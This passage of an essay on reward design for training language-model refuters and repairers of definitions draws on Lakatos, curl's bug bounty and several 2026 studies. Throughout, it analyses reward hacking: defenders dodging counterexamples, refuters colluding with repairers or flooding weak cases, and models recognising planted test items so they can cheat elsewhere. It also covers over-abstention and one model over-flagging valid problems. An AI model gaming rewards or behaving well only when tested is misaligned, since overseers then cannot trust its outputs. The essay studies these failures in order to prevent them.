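| Monster-barring | It isn't really a polyhedron. | An actor doesn't really "say" anything. |
| Exception-barring, one case at a time | The formula holds except for solids with cavities. | The definition holds except on stage. |
| Exception-barring by retreat | The formula holds for convex solids. | The definition holds for sworn testimony. |
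| Lemma-incorporation | The surface must lie flat once a face is gone. | The speaker must present the words as a belief. |

Monster-barring is the only reply in which the defender denies that the counterexample works. A defender who gives any of the other replies has conceded that it does. A grader could give the refuter the highest reward when the defender has to add a hidden assumption to the claim as an explicit condition.

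### How a defender can cheat

If the defender earns a reward whenever a refuter fails, training will favour Delta's tricks. The defender might learn to insist that actors don't really say anything, or that it always meant sincere speech. When a pupil refutes part of step 3, the Teacher could protect himself in the same way by saying "I meant", but he regards that as dishonest and openly replaces the step. A grader can enforce this standard by asking the defender to explain its main words before the attack and treating any later "I meant" as a repair.

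But defenders are sometimes right to reject a case. One pupil offers a cylinder as a polyhedron with three faces, two edges and no corners, so that V − E + F = 1, and others in the class treat it as a joke. If defenders were never allowed to reject a case, refuters could win with cases like the cylinder. It is better to ask a blind group whether a cylinder is a polyhedron, or whether an actor on stage says something.

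A defender can also describe the case differently, a subtler defence that Lakatos calls monster-adjustment. One of the class's counterexamples is a spiky solid with 12 faces shaped like five-pointed stars, for which 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. A pupil called Rho describes it as 60 ordinary triangles, and then 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Rho hasn't changed any definition, and both descriptions are accurate. A defender of the running definition could similarly argue that the actor is really saying, "In this play, I have done the deed," which he believes.

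A grader can test such a move by applying it to an undisputed lie. By the same reasoning, a con man selling a bridge he doesn't own could be saying, "In my story, I own this bridge," and so wouldn't be lying. The move protects the definition from the actor counterexample, but the definition then no longer covers a clear case of lying.

A defender can also be too weak. It may overlook an obvious answer or give in because the refuter sounds confident, and then a bad case would earn a reward. The judge should therefore check the case itself rather than treat a concession as proof.

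### Several versions of the same claim

When the pupils can't agree about what a polyhedron is, the Teacher asks for a counterexample that counts as a polyhedron under even the strictest of their definitions. He excludes only the definition that makes the formula true automatically. The picture frame qualifies because it satisfies every other definition proposed so far.

A strongest-version rule applies this idea to any claim. Several writers who have seen no counterexamples each state the claim as carefully as they can, and the refuter's case must defeat every version. One writer might keep the running definition, while another writes, "To lie is to deliberately say something you don't believe." The actor case defeats both versions, but the sleep-talker case defeats only the original.

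The rule works because careful writers often avoid trivial exceptions without being shown them. Suppose half of them would rule out accidental speech, but only one in ten would replace "say" with "assert". With five independent writers, the sleep-talker would defeat every version only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and the actor 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The actor is nearly 20 times as likely to earn a reward, but the grader still rejects this good counterexample 41% of the time. A reward equal to the share of versions defeated would be less strict, averaging 0.9 for the actor and 0.5 for the sleep-talker.

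Mathematicians have recently run into many counterexamples that this rule would stop. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, had GPT models try to prove or refute 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent papers. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Some of the counterexamples were extremely simple, such as a graph with a single point, or the trivial group, an algebraic structure with only one element. The models sometimes wrote that an example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", and often then listed amendments that would exclude it. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures sometimes meant the amended version.

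A model that finds a loophole can sometimes amend the claim to close it. A grader could require the refuter to do this, and give full reward only for a case that also defeats the amended claim. But the refuter would soon learn to write amendments that are easy to defeat, so someone else should write them.

Jenne and colleagues had the models retry each unsolved conjecture, for up to three attempts in total. Another copy of the model checked the counterexamples, and a model reviewer classified about 60% of those that passed in the first two rounds as standard examples that a specialist would try early. The third round produced only six counterexamples, which typically needed less obvious constructions or longer arguments. Giving a refuter claims that have already survived some attacks may therefore remove many easy counterexamples. It may also remove good ones, since a simple counterexample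 can expose a real mistake.

The rule has its own loopholes. Five copies of one model may all forget about sleep-talkers, and a writer who wants to protect the claim can hedge it until it no longer claims anything. The grader can reduce hedging by requiring every version to give the right answer on a list of clear cases, including some lies. It also has to stop writers from replacing the view with a different one. If a writer changed the verb to "assert", the actor counterexample would earn nothing, even though it refutes what the defender wrote.

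### What a repair costs

A grader can give a reward in proportion to how much the claim has to change, instead of a yes or no. After a person or model rewrites the definition to handle the counterexample, the grader could count the words added, the conditions replaced, or the agreed cases lost. An agreed case is one whose verdict nobody disputes, and a repair loses it if the old definition classified it correctly and the new one doesn't.

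| Counterexample | Repair | Words added | Conditions replaced | Agreed cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sleep-talker | Add "deliberately" | 1 | 0 of 2 | None |
| The actor | Change "say" to "assert" | 0 | 1 of 2 | None |
| The poker professional | Add "or for money" | 3 | 0 of 1 | Plumbing becomes a game. |
| The poker professional | Change "done for fun" to "usually done for fun" | 1 | 1 of 1 | Swimming on doctor's orders becomes a game. |
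| The poker professional | Change "done for fun" to "that has rules and a winner" | 3 | 1 of 1 | Playing catch stops being a game. |

The number of words a repair adds is a poor measure. It gives the sleep-talker a higher score than the actor, because the repair for the actor replaces "say" with "assert" and adds no words. It would also reward refuters more whenever the repairer was long-winded.

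Counting replaced conditions works better. The sleep-talker case leaves both parts of the definition in place, the actor case removes one, and the poker professional case removes the only condition in "a game is an activity done for fun". But someone has to decide what counts as a condition and whether a change replaces it. And the patch "or for money" would count as replacing no conditions, although it turns every paid job into a game.

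The agreed cases immediately show what is wrong with that patch. They also show that the poker professional is hard to accommodate, since every repair in the table loses something. But they don't show that the actor matters, because the repair using "assert" handles him without losing any case.

The measures work best together. The grader can reject any repair that loses an agreed case, then base the reward on the fewest conditions that any remaining repair replaces. If no repair remains, the refuter earns the maximum. Under this rule the poker professional earns the most, the actor comes next and the sleep-talker earns nothing. It may therefore help to add a small fixed reward for any valid counterexample.

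### Who writes the repair

The size of the repair is a reliable measure of a counterexample only if the repairer is good at finding small fixes. Suppose the counterexample to a definition of lying is a sleep-talker who says something false. Adding "deliberately" would fix the definition, but if the repairer misses this and rewrites the whole definition, the counterexample looks far more damaging than it is. A refuter rewarded for forcing large repairs would then learn which stories confuse the repairer, whether or not they reveal anything about lying.

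Current models, acting as repairers, would often make the reward too large. The repairers in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment often answered even a valid counterexample with a "laundry list" of exceptions, and they kept lengthening definitions when most of the attacks were bad. A reward based on changes to the wording would have gone to many worthless counterexamples. The grader should therefore check that a counterexample is valid before anyone repairs the definition.

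It also helps to use several repairers and base the counterexample's reward on the smallest acceptable repair. If each of three independent repairers has a 60% chance of finding the one-word patch, all three will miss it only about 6% of the time. However, repairers that earn more for small repairs have a motive to bar monsters by adding vague words that can exclude any counterexample. A repairer could define lying as "genuinely" saying something you don't believe, then use "genuinely" to exclude the actor, the sleep-talker and any later counterexample. The grader has to reject such words, as the Teacher rejected the definition that made the formula true automatically.

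The refuter and the repairer can also end up cooperating, especially if one model plays both parts. To prevent this kind of cooperation, Wang and colleagues trained separate models to write programs and tests in *Code-A1*. They explain that a single model that sees its own program can write trivial tests, because the reward for passing them makes up for the penalty for weak testing. Other developers prevented this by hiding the program from the test writer, but then the tests were too general to find bugs specific to that program. Hiding the claim isn't possible in the counterexample game, because the refuter has to read it to find a counterexample.

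If a refuter and a repairer shared the same parameters, and training rewarded both for larger repairs, large and unnecessary repairs would become more common. Even if only the refuter earned a reward, its habits could spread to the repairer, which might start treating the refuter's favourite kind of counterexample as fatal to any definition. Wang and colleagues used separate models with opposite rewards, so they could safely show each program to the test writer. Their 3-billion-parameter test writer scored 15.3% on a combined measure of accuracy and bug-catching, slightly above an untrained model more than twice its size (14.7%).

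Even with separation, a refuter can add a sentence to its case such as "Only a completely new definition can handle this." The repairer should therefore see the same neutral paraphrase as the blind groups.

Wang and colleagues also kept a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs had failed. A new program's reward depended equally on those tests and on new ones, so it couldn't earn a high reward by fixing one bug and bringing back another. Definitions need the same protection, because some conditions in Drucker and Mahowald's chains were added and later dropped. Testing each repair against a stored list of past counterexamples would catch one that handles the newest case but fails an old one.

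### Paying for useful criticism

No published experiment appears to have scored repairs to definitions, but researchers have trained critics with rewards based on how much they help another model. *Critique-RL* began with a small model solving school mathematics problems. A critic commented on each answer, the solver revised it, and the critic's reward depended on whether the answer was right before and after the revision. The researchers tried three rewards.

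| Solver's answer | Reward for a right final answer | Reward for improvement | Reward mainly for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then still right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, then still wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. It encouraged the solver to change nothing, which did less damage to right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but did little to stop the solver from spoiling right ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

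The researchers solved this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, it was rewarded only for correctly judging whether an answer was right. In the second, it was also rewarded when the revised answer was right, while smaller incentives preserved its accuracy in judging answers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the solver got 36.9% right without a critic, 46.1% with the best critic trained only on usefulness, and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic judged 82.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for the critic trained only on usefulness.

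Rewarding a refuter for the repairs it forces is closest to the reward for corrections, because the refuter gets nothing when a definition stays the same. This would probably lead it to attack sound definitions as readily as bad ones. The two-stage results suggest training it to recognise real exceptions first and rewarding it for repairs later.

Training a critic to judge answers has problems too. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded critiques only for reaching the right verdict on an answer. They found this reward noisy because nobody checked the reasoning, though repeated sampling reduced the noise. Wrong answers also outnumbered right ones in the training data. When the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, the share of correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from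 74.9% to 78.6%. The imbalance is even greater for definitions, since nearly every short one is wrong.

The closest test of whether counterexamples help with repairs comes from software. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained a model to fix failed proofs that a program does what its specification requires. A checking program accepts or rejects each proof, but its error messages often give little information about the cause. The model therefore first described a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the failed part of the proof was false, and then wrote a repair. It earned most of its reward when the checker accepted the repair, and nothing if it had altered the program or the specification. Without that rule, the model could have avoided the counterexample by changing what it had to prove.

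In one example, a program reads a list of prices to find the largest profit from buying once and selling later. The claim in the failed proof was that the best profit found so far is always at least as large as any profit in the whole list. The model's counterexample was the list 5, 3, 7. Before the program has read anything, its best profit is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 earns 2. This also shows that the claim can be fixed by limiting it to the prices already read.

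Sun and colleagues then gave three other models 118 difficult failed proofs to repair. Each model saw the same proof and error message, along with either a diagnosis in ordinary reasoning or a counterexample from the trained model.

| Repairer | Proofs fixed with ordinary reasoning | Proofs fixed with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 (31.4%) | 46 (39.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 14 (11.9%) | 23 (19.5%) |
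| Qwen3-Coder | 16 (13.6%) | 18 (15.3%) |

Two of the three repairers fixed nine more proofs each, and the third fixed two more. These are modest gains on a small sample, but collusion can't explain them, because the model that wrote the counterexamples had no part in the repairs. For Sonnet, most of the gain came from training that model with reinforcement learning. Counterexamples from a version without this training raised Sonnet's success rate only to 32.2%.

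A counterexample can be useful without being valid. Sun and colleagues don't guarantee that their model's counterexamples are correct, and the model sometimes invents what a program does. The story about the out-of-date train time could prompt a defender to add "whether or not it's actually false" to the running definition. That would make the definition clearer, but the refuter would have earned its reward by attacking a straw man. A grader that rewards usefulness still needs to check validity separately.

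Philosophy also has no program that can check a finished definition. The nearest substitute is a hidden list of agreed cases. If independent repairers get 28 of 40 cases right with the old definition and 34 after seeing the counterexample, the refuter has helped with six. The actor counterexample would score higher than the sleep-talker, because repairing the definition with "assert" settles many more cases than repairing it with "deliberately". But the list can contain only cases someone has already thought of. A list drawn up in 1962 would probably have had no cases of justified beliefs that were true by luck, so a refuter that invented Gettier's cases would have earned no reward.

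## Penalties, the option to pass, and planted items

In the simple reward loop, the refuter loses nothing when the grader rejects a case, so it maximizes its expected reward by submitting a case against every claim, even when the case is weak. A developer can change this by letting the refuter pass (answer "no counterexample") and by penalizing it for rejected cases.

### When an attempt pays

Suppose an accepted case earns 1, a rejected case loses *c*, and passing earns 0. If a case has a chance *a* of being accepted, submitting it earns *a* − *c*(1 − *a*) on average. Submitting therefore beats passing when *a* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% at *c* = 1 and 80% at *c* = 4. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) used this scoring with *c* = 4 for assistants that look up answers in a collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the threshold in the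 instructions, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess.

The rule depends on the chance that the judge accepts the case, not on the chance that the case is good. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted about 88% of the cases that a human rater approved and 47% of those that the rater rejected. With such a judge, a case that has a chance *p* of being good has this chance of acceptance:

*a* = 0.88*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*) = 0.47 + 0.41*p*

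| Fine (*c*) | Chance of acceptance needed | Chance of being good needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | None: every case pays |
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 67% | 48% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 89% | No case pays |

With a fine equal to the reward, submitting a case is still worthwhile when it is 93% likely to be bad. To make submission worthwhile only when the case has at least an even chance of being good, the developer needs a fine of about twice the reward. Fines below about 0.9 times the reward deter nothing, because even a worthless case has a 47% chance of success.

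These thresholds change during training. If the refuter finds a style that gets 70% of its bad cases accepted, every case has a positive expected reward at *c* = 2, and the developer has to raise the fine to about 3.8 to again require an even chance that a case is good. If bad cases become as likely to be accepted as good ones, no fine can discourage only the bad ones, and the refuter should submit either everything or nothing.

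The 47% is also an average, and any kind of bad case that Opus accepts nearly every time would still earn a net reward. A penalty discourages cases the judge is unsure about, whether they are good or bad.

### Silence on hard claims

A penalty that stops bad cases can also stop good ones. At the early cases' 60% acceptance rate, a refuter that could not tell which of its cases were good would gain 0.2 per case at *c* = 1 and lose 0.2 at *c* = 2. At the higher penalty it should always pass, even though the average rater approved about a third of the cases, because it could gain only by picking out its better ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model a reason to do this but does not ensure that it knows its own chance of success.

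Training can make a model pass on more questions than the payoffs justify. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where attempts lose on average and the model's willingness to attempt one question affects its willingness to attempt others. Losses on hard questions then make it pass on easy ones too. Developers usually keep a model near its original behaviour by penalising drift, but this pull weakens along with the reward signal as attempts become rare, so nothing returns the model to attempting questions. In a test on a small model, it took only ten training steps for the fine for failed attempts to make the model pass on questions it could still solve. Its average reward rose towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart.

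Training can also change the size of the fine without anyone noticing. Suppose the refuter responds to the same claim eight times, passing seven times and submitting one case. Some common training algorithms rescale the eight rewards by their spread. After rescaling, a rejected case counts as −2.65 whether *c* was 2 or 10, and an accepted one counts as +2.65. As long as attempts are this rare, the fine is in effect *c* = 1, and a 7% chance of a good case is enough to make submitting worthwhile.

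Che and colleagues suggest training the model to always answer and state its confidence, and discarding low-confidence answers only after training. They score the stated confidence with a rule that favours honesty: 1 minus the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, saying "30%" earns 0.79 on average and saying "90%" earns 0.43. In their experiments, this method raised both accuracy and the number of questions answered. A refuter trained this way would keep looking for cases against hard definitions. But if the outcome is the judge's verdict, the refuter would learn to predict those verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

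*TIAR* (2026) instead makes the reward for passing depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. The reward is 1 if they all fail and −1 if they all succeed. This would stop a refuter from passing on "a game is an activity done for fun", which it can easily refute. But it would further raise the reward for passing on a much-repaired definition, where a rare good counterexample is most valuable.

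### Unequal payoffs in practice

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a reward with four payoffs to train the model that receives criticism, not the critic. The model answered a science question, read a comment that challenged, questioned or supported its answer, and answered again. Its reward depended on both answers. A refuter faces a similar choice between leaving a definition alone and declaring it wrong, so the same payoffs could apply to it.

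| First answer, then second | Reward | Equivalent for a refuter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +1.0 | Refuting a flawed definition |
| Right, then wrong | −1.0 | Claiming to refute a sound definition |
| Right, then right | +0.6 | Passing on a sound definition |
| Wrong, then wrong | −0.1 | Passing on a flawed definition |

Suppose the refuter has a case that is good if the definition is flawed and bad if it is sound. With these payoffs, submitting the case is better than passing only if the definition has at least a 59% chance of being flawed. Passing now has a downside, but a correct pass earns more than half as much as a correct attack.

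Rewarding only a correct final answer barely helped. A 9-billion-parameter model trained that way corrected 3.9% of its answers after the comment and changed 3.7% from right to wrong. Rewarding the four outcomes separately raised corrections to 7.5% and lowered right-to-wrong changes to 3.3%, and tuning the weights cut those changes to 2.2%. The results were sensitive to the size of the smallest penalty. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5% to 5.1%, but at 0.4 corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers. A heavy penalty for overlooking a flaw would probably have a similar effect on a refuter, making it attack sound definitions.

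Xu and colleagues could use this reward because their questions had known answers. To use it for definitions, a grader would have to know which definitions are sound.

### Definitions with known answers

Designers can create such knowledge by planting items whose answers they have settled in advance. Suppose a card club's rules define a bluff as a false statement about one's own cards, made to another player during a hand. The refuter sees these rules and a claim about what counts as a bluff in this club. If the claim repeats all the conditions, it is true by stipulation and the refuter should pass. Vague wording such as "during a hand" does no harm, because it is equally vague in the rules and the claim.

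If the designers leave out "during a hand", the claim has a known flaw. A good counterexample is a player who, on the way home, falsely tells another that she had held two aces. The missing condition is the only difference between the claim and the rules, so any valid counterexample has to involve it. A grader can check whether it does without asking what people mean by "bluff".

The share of sound items that the refuter attacks is a direct measure of false refutations. If the grader sends those attacks to the judge as usual, every one the judge accepts is a mistake, so the developer can also see how the judge's false acceptance rate changes as the refuter learns.

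Planted claims known to be sound can also remove the incentive to attack everything. Suppose the refuter has learned to get 88% of all its cases accepted, good or bad, and *c* = 1. Its average reward for attacking an ordinary claim is 0.76. If a tenth of the claims are sound plants, the penalty for attacking one has to be about 7 to bring the average reward for attacking everything down to zero. Sound plants don't help with bad cases against definitions that really are flawed, so the planted items with a known flaw are included to catch those.

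The closest existing test comes from engineering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some of the designs were physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load, and two independent methods of calculation confirmed which ones. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, but it also flagged 18 of the 38 valid problems as impossible. The other 11 models flagged none of the valid problems. A test with only impossible designs would have missed this difference, just as a test with only flawed definitions can't distinguish a refuter that finds real flaws from one that attacks everything.

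How a question is asked also affects whether a model rejects an impossible problem. When Claude Opus 5 had to work out a full set of results, it rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams, and in some replies it stated that the load was too high but still reported the problem as solved. On new designs, when Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, it rejected all 40 impossible ones and none of the feasible ones. Similarly, a refuter that has to write a counterexample may write one against a definition it would call sound if asked. The program could first ask whether the definition has a counterexample, and request a case only if the answer is yes.

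### Recognising the plants

A refuter that can recognise planted items can behave well on them and cheat on everything else. House rules are easy to recognise, since few ordinary definitions come with a rulebook. Training could produce this behaviour just by strengthening the habit of being careful when a rulebook appears, even if the refuter learned nothing about tests.

Yang and Wang checked their problems for such clues by measuring how well the stated load or speed alone separated impossible designs from valid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their new problems scored 0.48–0.57, but the set from their earlier study scored 0.94–1.00. In that earlier set, a model could have spotted nearly every impossible design by noticing an extreme number. Designers of planted definitions could run the same kind of check by training a simple program to tell plants from ordinary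 claims by length and vocabulary.

Planting both sound and flawed claims about the same rulebook keeps the refuter from passing on every rulebook claim. The refuter could still be honest about rulebooks and dishonest about ordinary concepts such as friendship, so some planted items have to look like the ordinary claims, for example "a grandmother is the mother of a parent". Few everyday words have definitions this safe, and designers can be wrong about them, in which case a heavy fine would punish the refuter for finding a real exception. The heaviest fines should therefore apply only to items that are true by stipulation, and people should read any attack on the other sound items before the grader imposes a fine.

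### Paying less for repetition

Planted items won't stop a refuter from reusing one real but dull exception, such as the hypnotist. Rewarding each device only once would stop this. A gentler novelty rule gives a reward of 1 for the first use, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. With an 88% chance of acceptance and *c* = 1, the hypnotist then has a positive expected reward for the first seven uses and a negative one after that.

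The rule needs a way to recognise repeated counterexamples. Comparing their wording is easy to evade, because the refuter can replace the hypnotist with a brain implant. Comparing the smallest repair each one requires works better, since adding "deliberately" handles the hypnotist, the implant and the sleep-talker.

Some repetition is legitimate, because many short definitions do leave out "deliberately". Repeats should therefore earn less, but without a separate penalty. The novelty bonus should apply only after a case has passed the other checks, or the refuter will earn it for strange cases that fail them.

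### Paying people for flaws

People have faced similar payoffs. In April 2019 the open-source project curl, whose program transfers data over the internet, began paying for reports of security flaws. According to *The pressure*, the first in a collection of posts by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, the project confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 for them. For years more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws poured in. Stenberg thought that money was a big part of the reason, and that senders lost almost nothing by submitting a bad report. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

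The payoff rule explains the flood of reports. The average reward was about $1,150, so even at a 5% success rate a report was worth about $58 to its sender, and AI had made reports almost free to write. A $60 fee per report would have made the average report unprofitable, while a reporter who was right 15% of the time would still have made a profit. Stenberg rejected a fee because it would be complicated to collect internationally and would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

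Gentler penalties failed. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day. Penalties are easier to enforce when training a refuter, because a model can't refuse a penalty or return under another name.

The changes after the money stopped are harder to interpret. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April the junk had disappeared, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reports involved AI. Removing the reward probably drove away the worst reporters, but AI tools were improving at the same time and the project had briefly moved to a different reporting site, so nobody can separate the causes. The reports also included very detailed duplicates,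 which suggests that independent searches with similar tools often find the same flaws. This supports paying less for duplicates without treating them as evidence of cheating.

Even better reports exaggerated. Stenberg (2026) describes 45 AI findings about curl: 36 ordinary bugs, five vulnerabilities, three that were not bugs, and one that had the problem backwards. He found the reports good but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities." Like the sleep-talker counterexample, most of them identified a real flaw but overstated its importance.

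### What survives the filter

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 very difficult questions for language models. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that models got wrong. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and the roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed went to human reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. Experts who later checked samples for the organisers disagreed with about 15% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

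A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found more problems. It confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The uncertain questions should not all be counted as errors, because they include some from fields where the auditors could not settle the answer. Correcting questions whose wording or answer was wrong raised the models' accuracy on them by 30–40 percentage points, so many of the models' apparent failures had come from errors in the benchmark.

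The filter made this likely. A model "fails" a question when its answer differs from the contributor's, which can happen because either one is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions had wrong answers, and that models failed 95% of those and 15% of the sound ones. These invented rates would let through 19% of the questions, about the same share as 13,000 out of 70,000. A quarter of the questions that got through would have wrong answers, five times the share among those submitted.

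A grader that keeps accepted counterexamples likewise keeps some of the judge's mistakes, because a case can succeed when either the definition or the judge is wrong. Nearly half of the early cases that Opus accepted were good by a typical rater's standard. If Opus had the same error rates on a well-repaired definition, where perhaps 5% of the submitted cases are good, only 9% of the cases it accepted would be good. An accepted counterexample is therefore weaker evidence when the definition is harder to refute, so a developer should focus human checking on accepted cases against the definitions that have survived longest.
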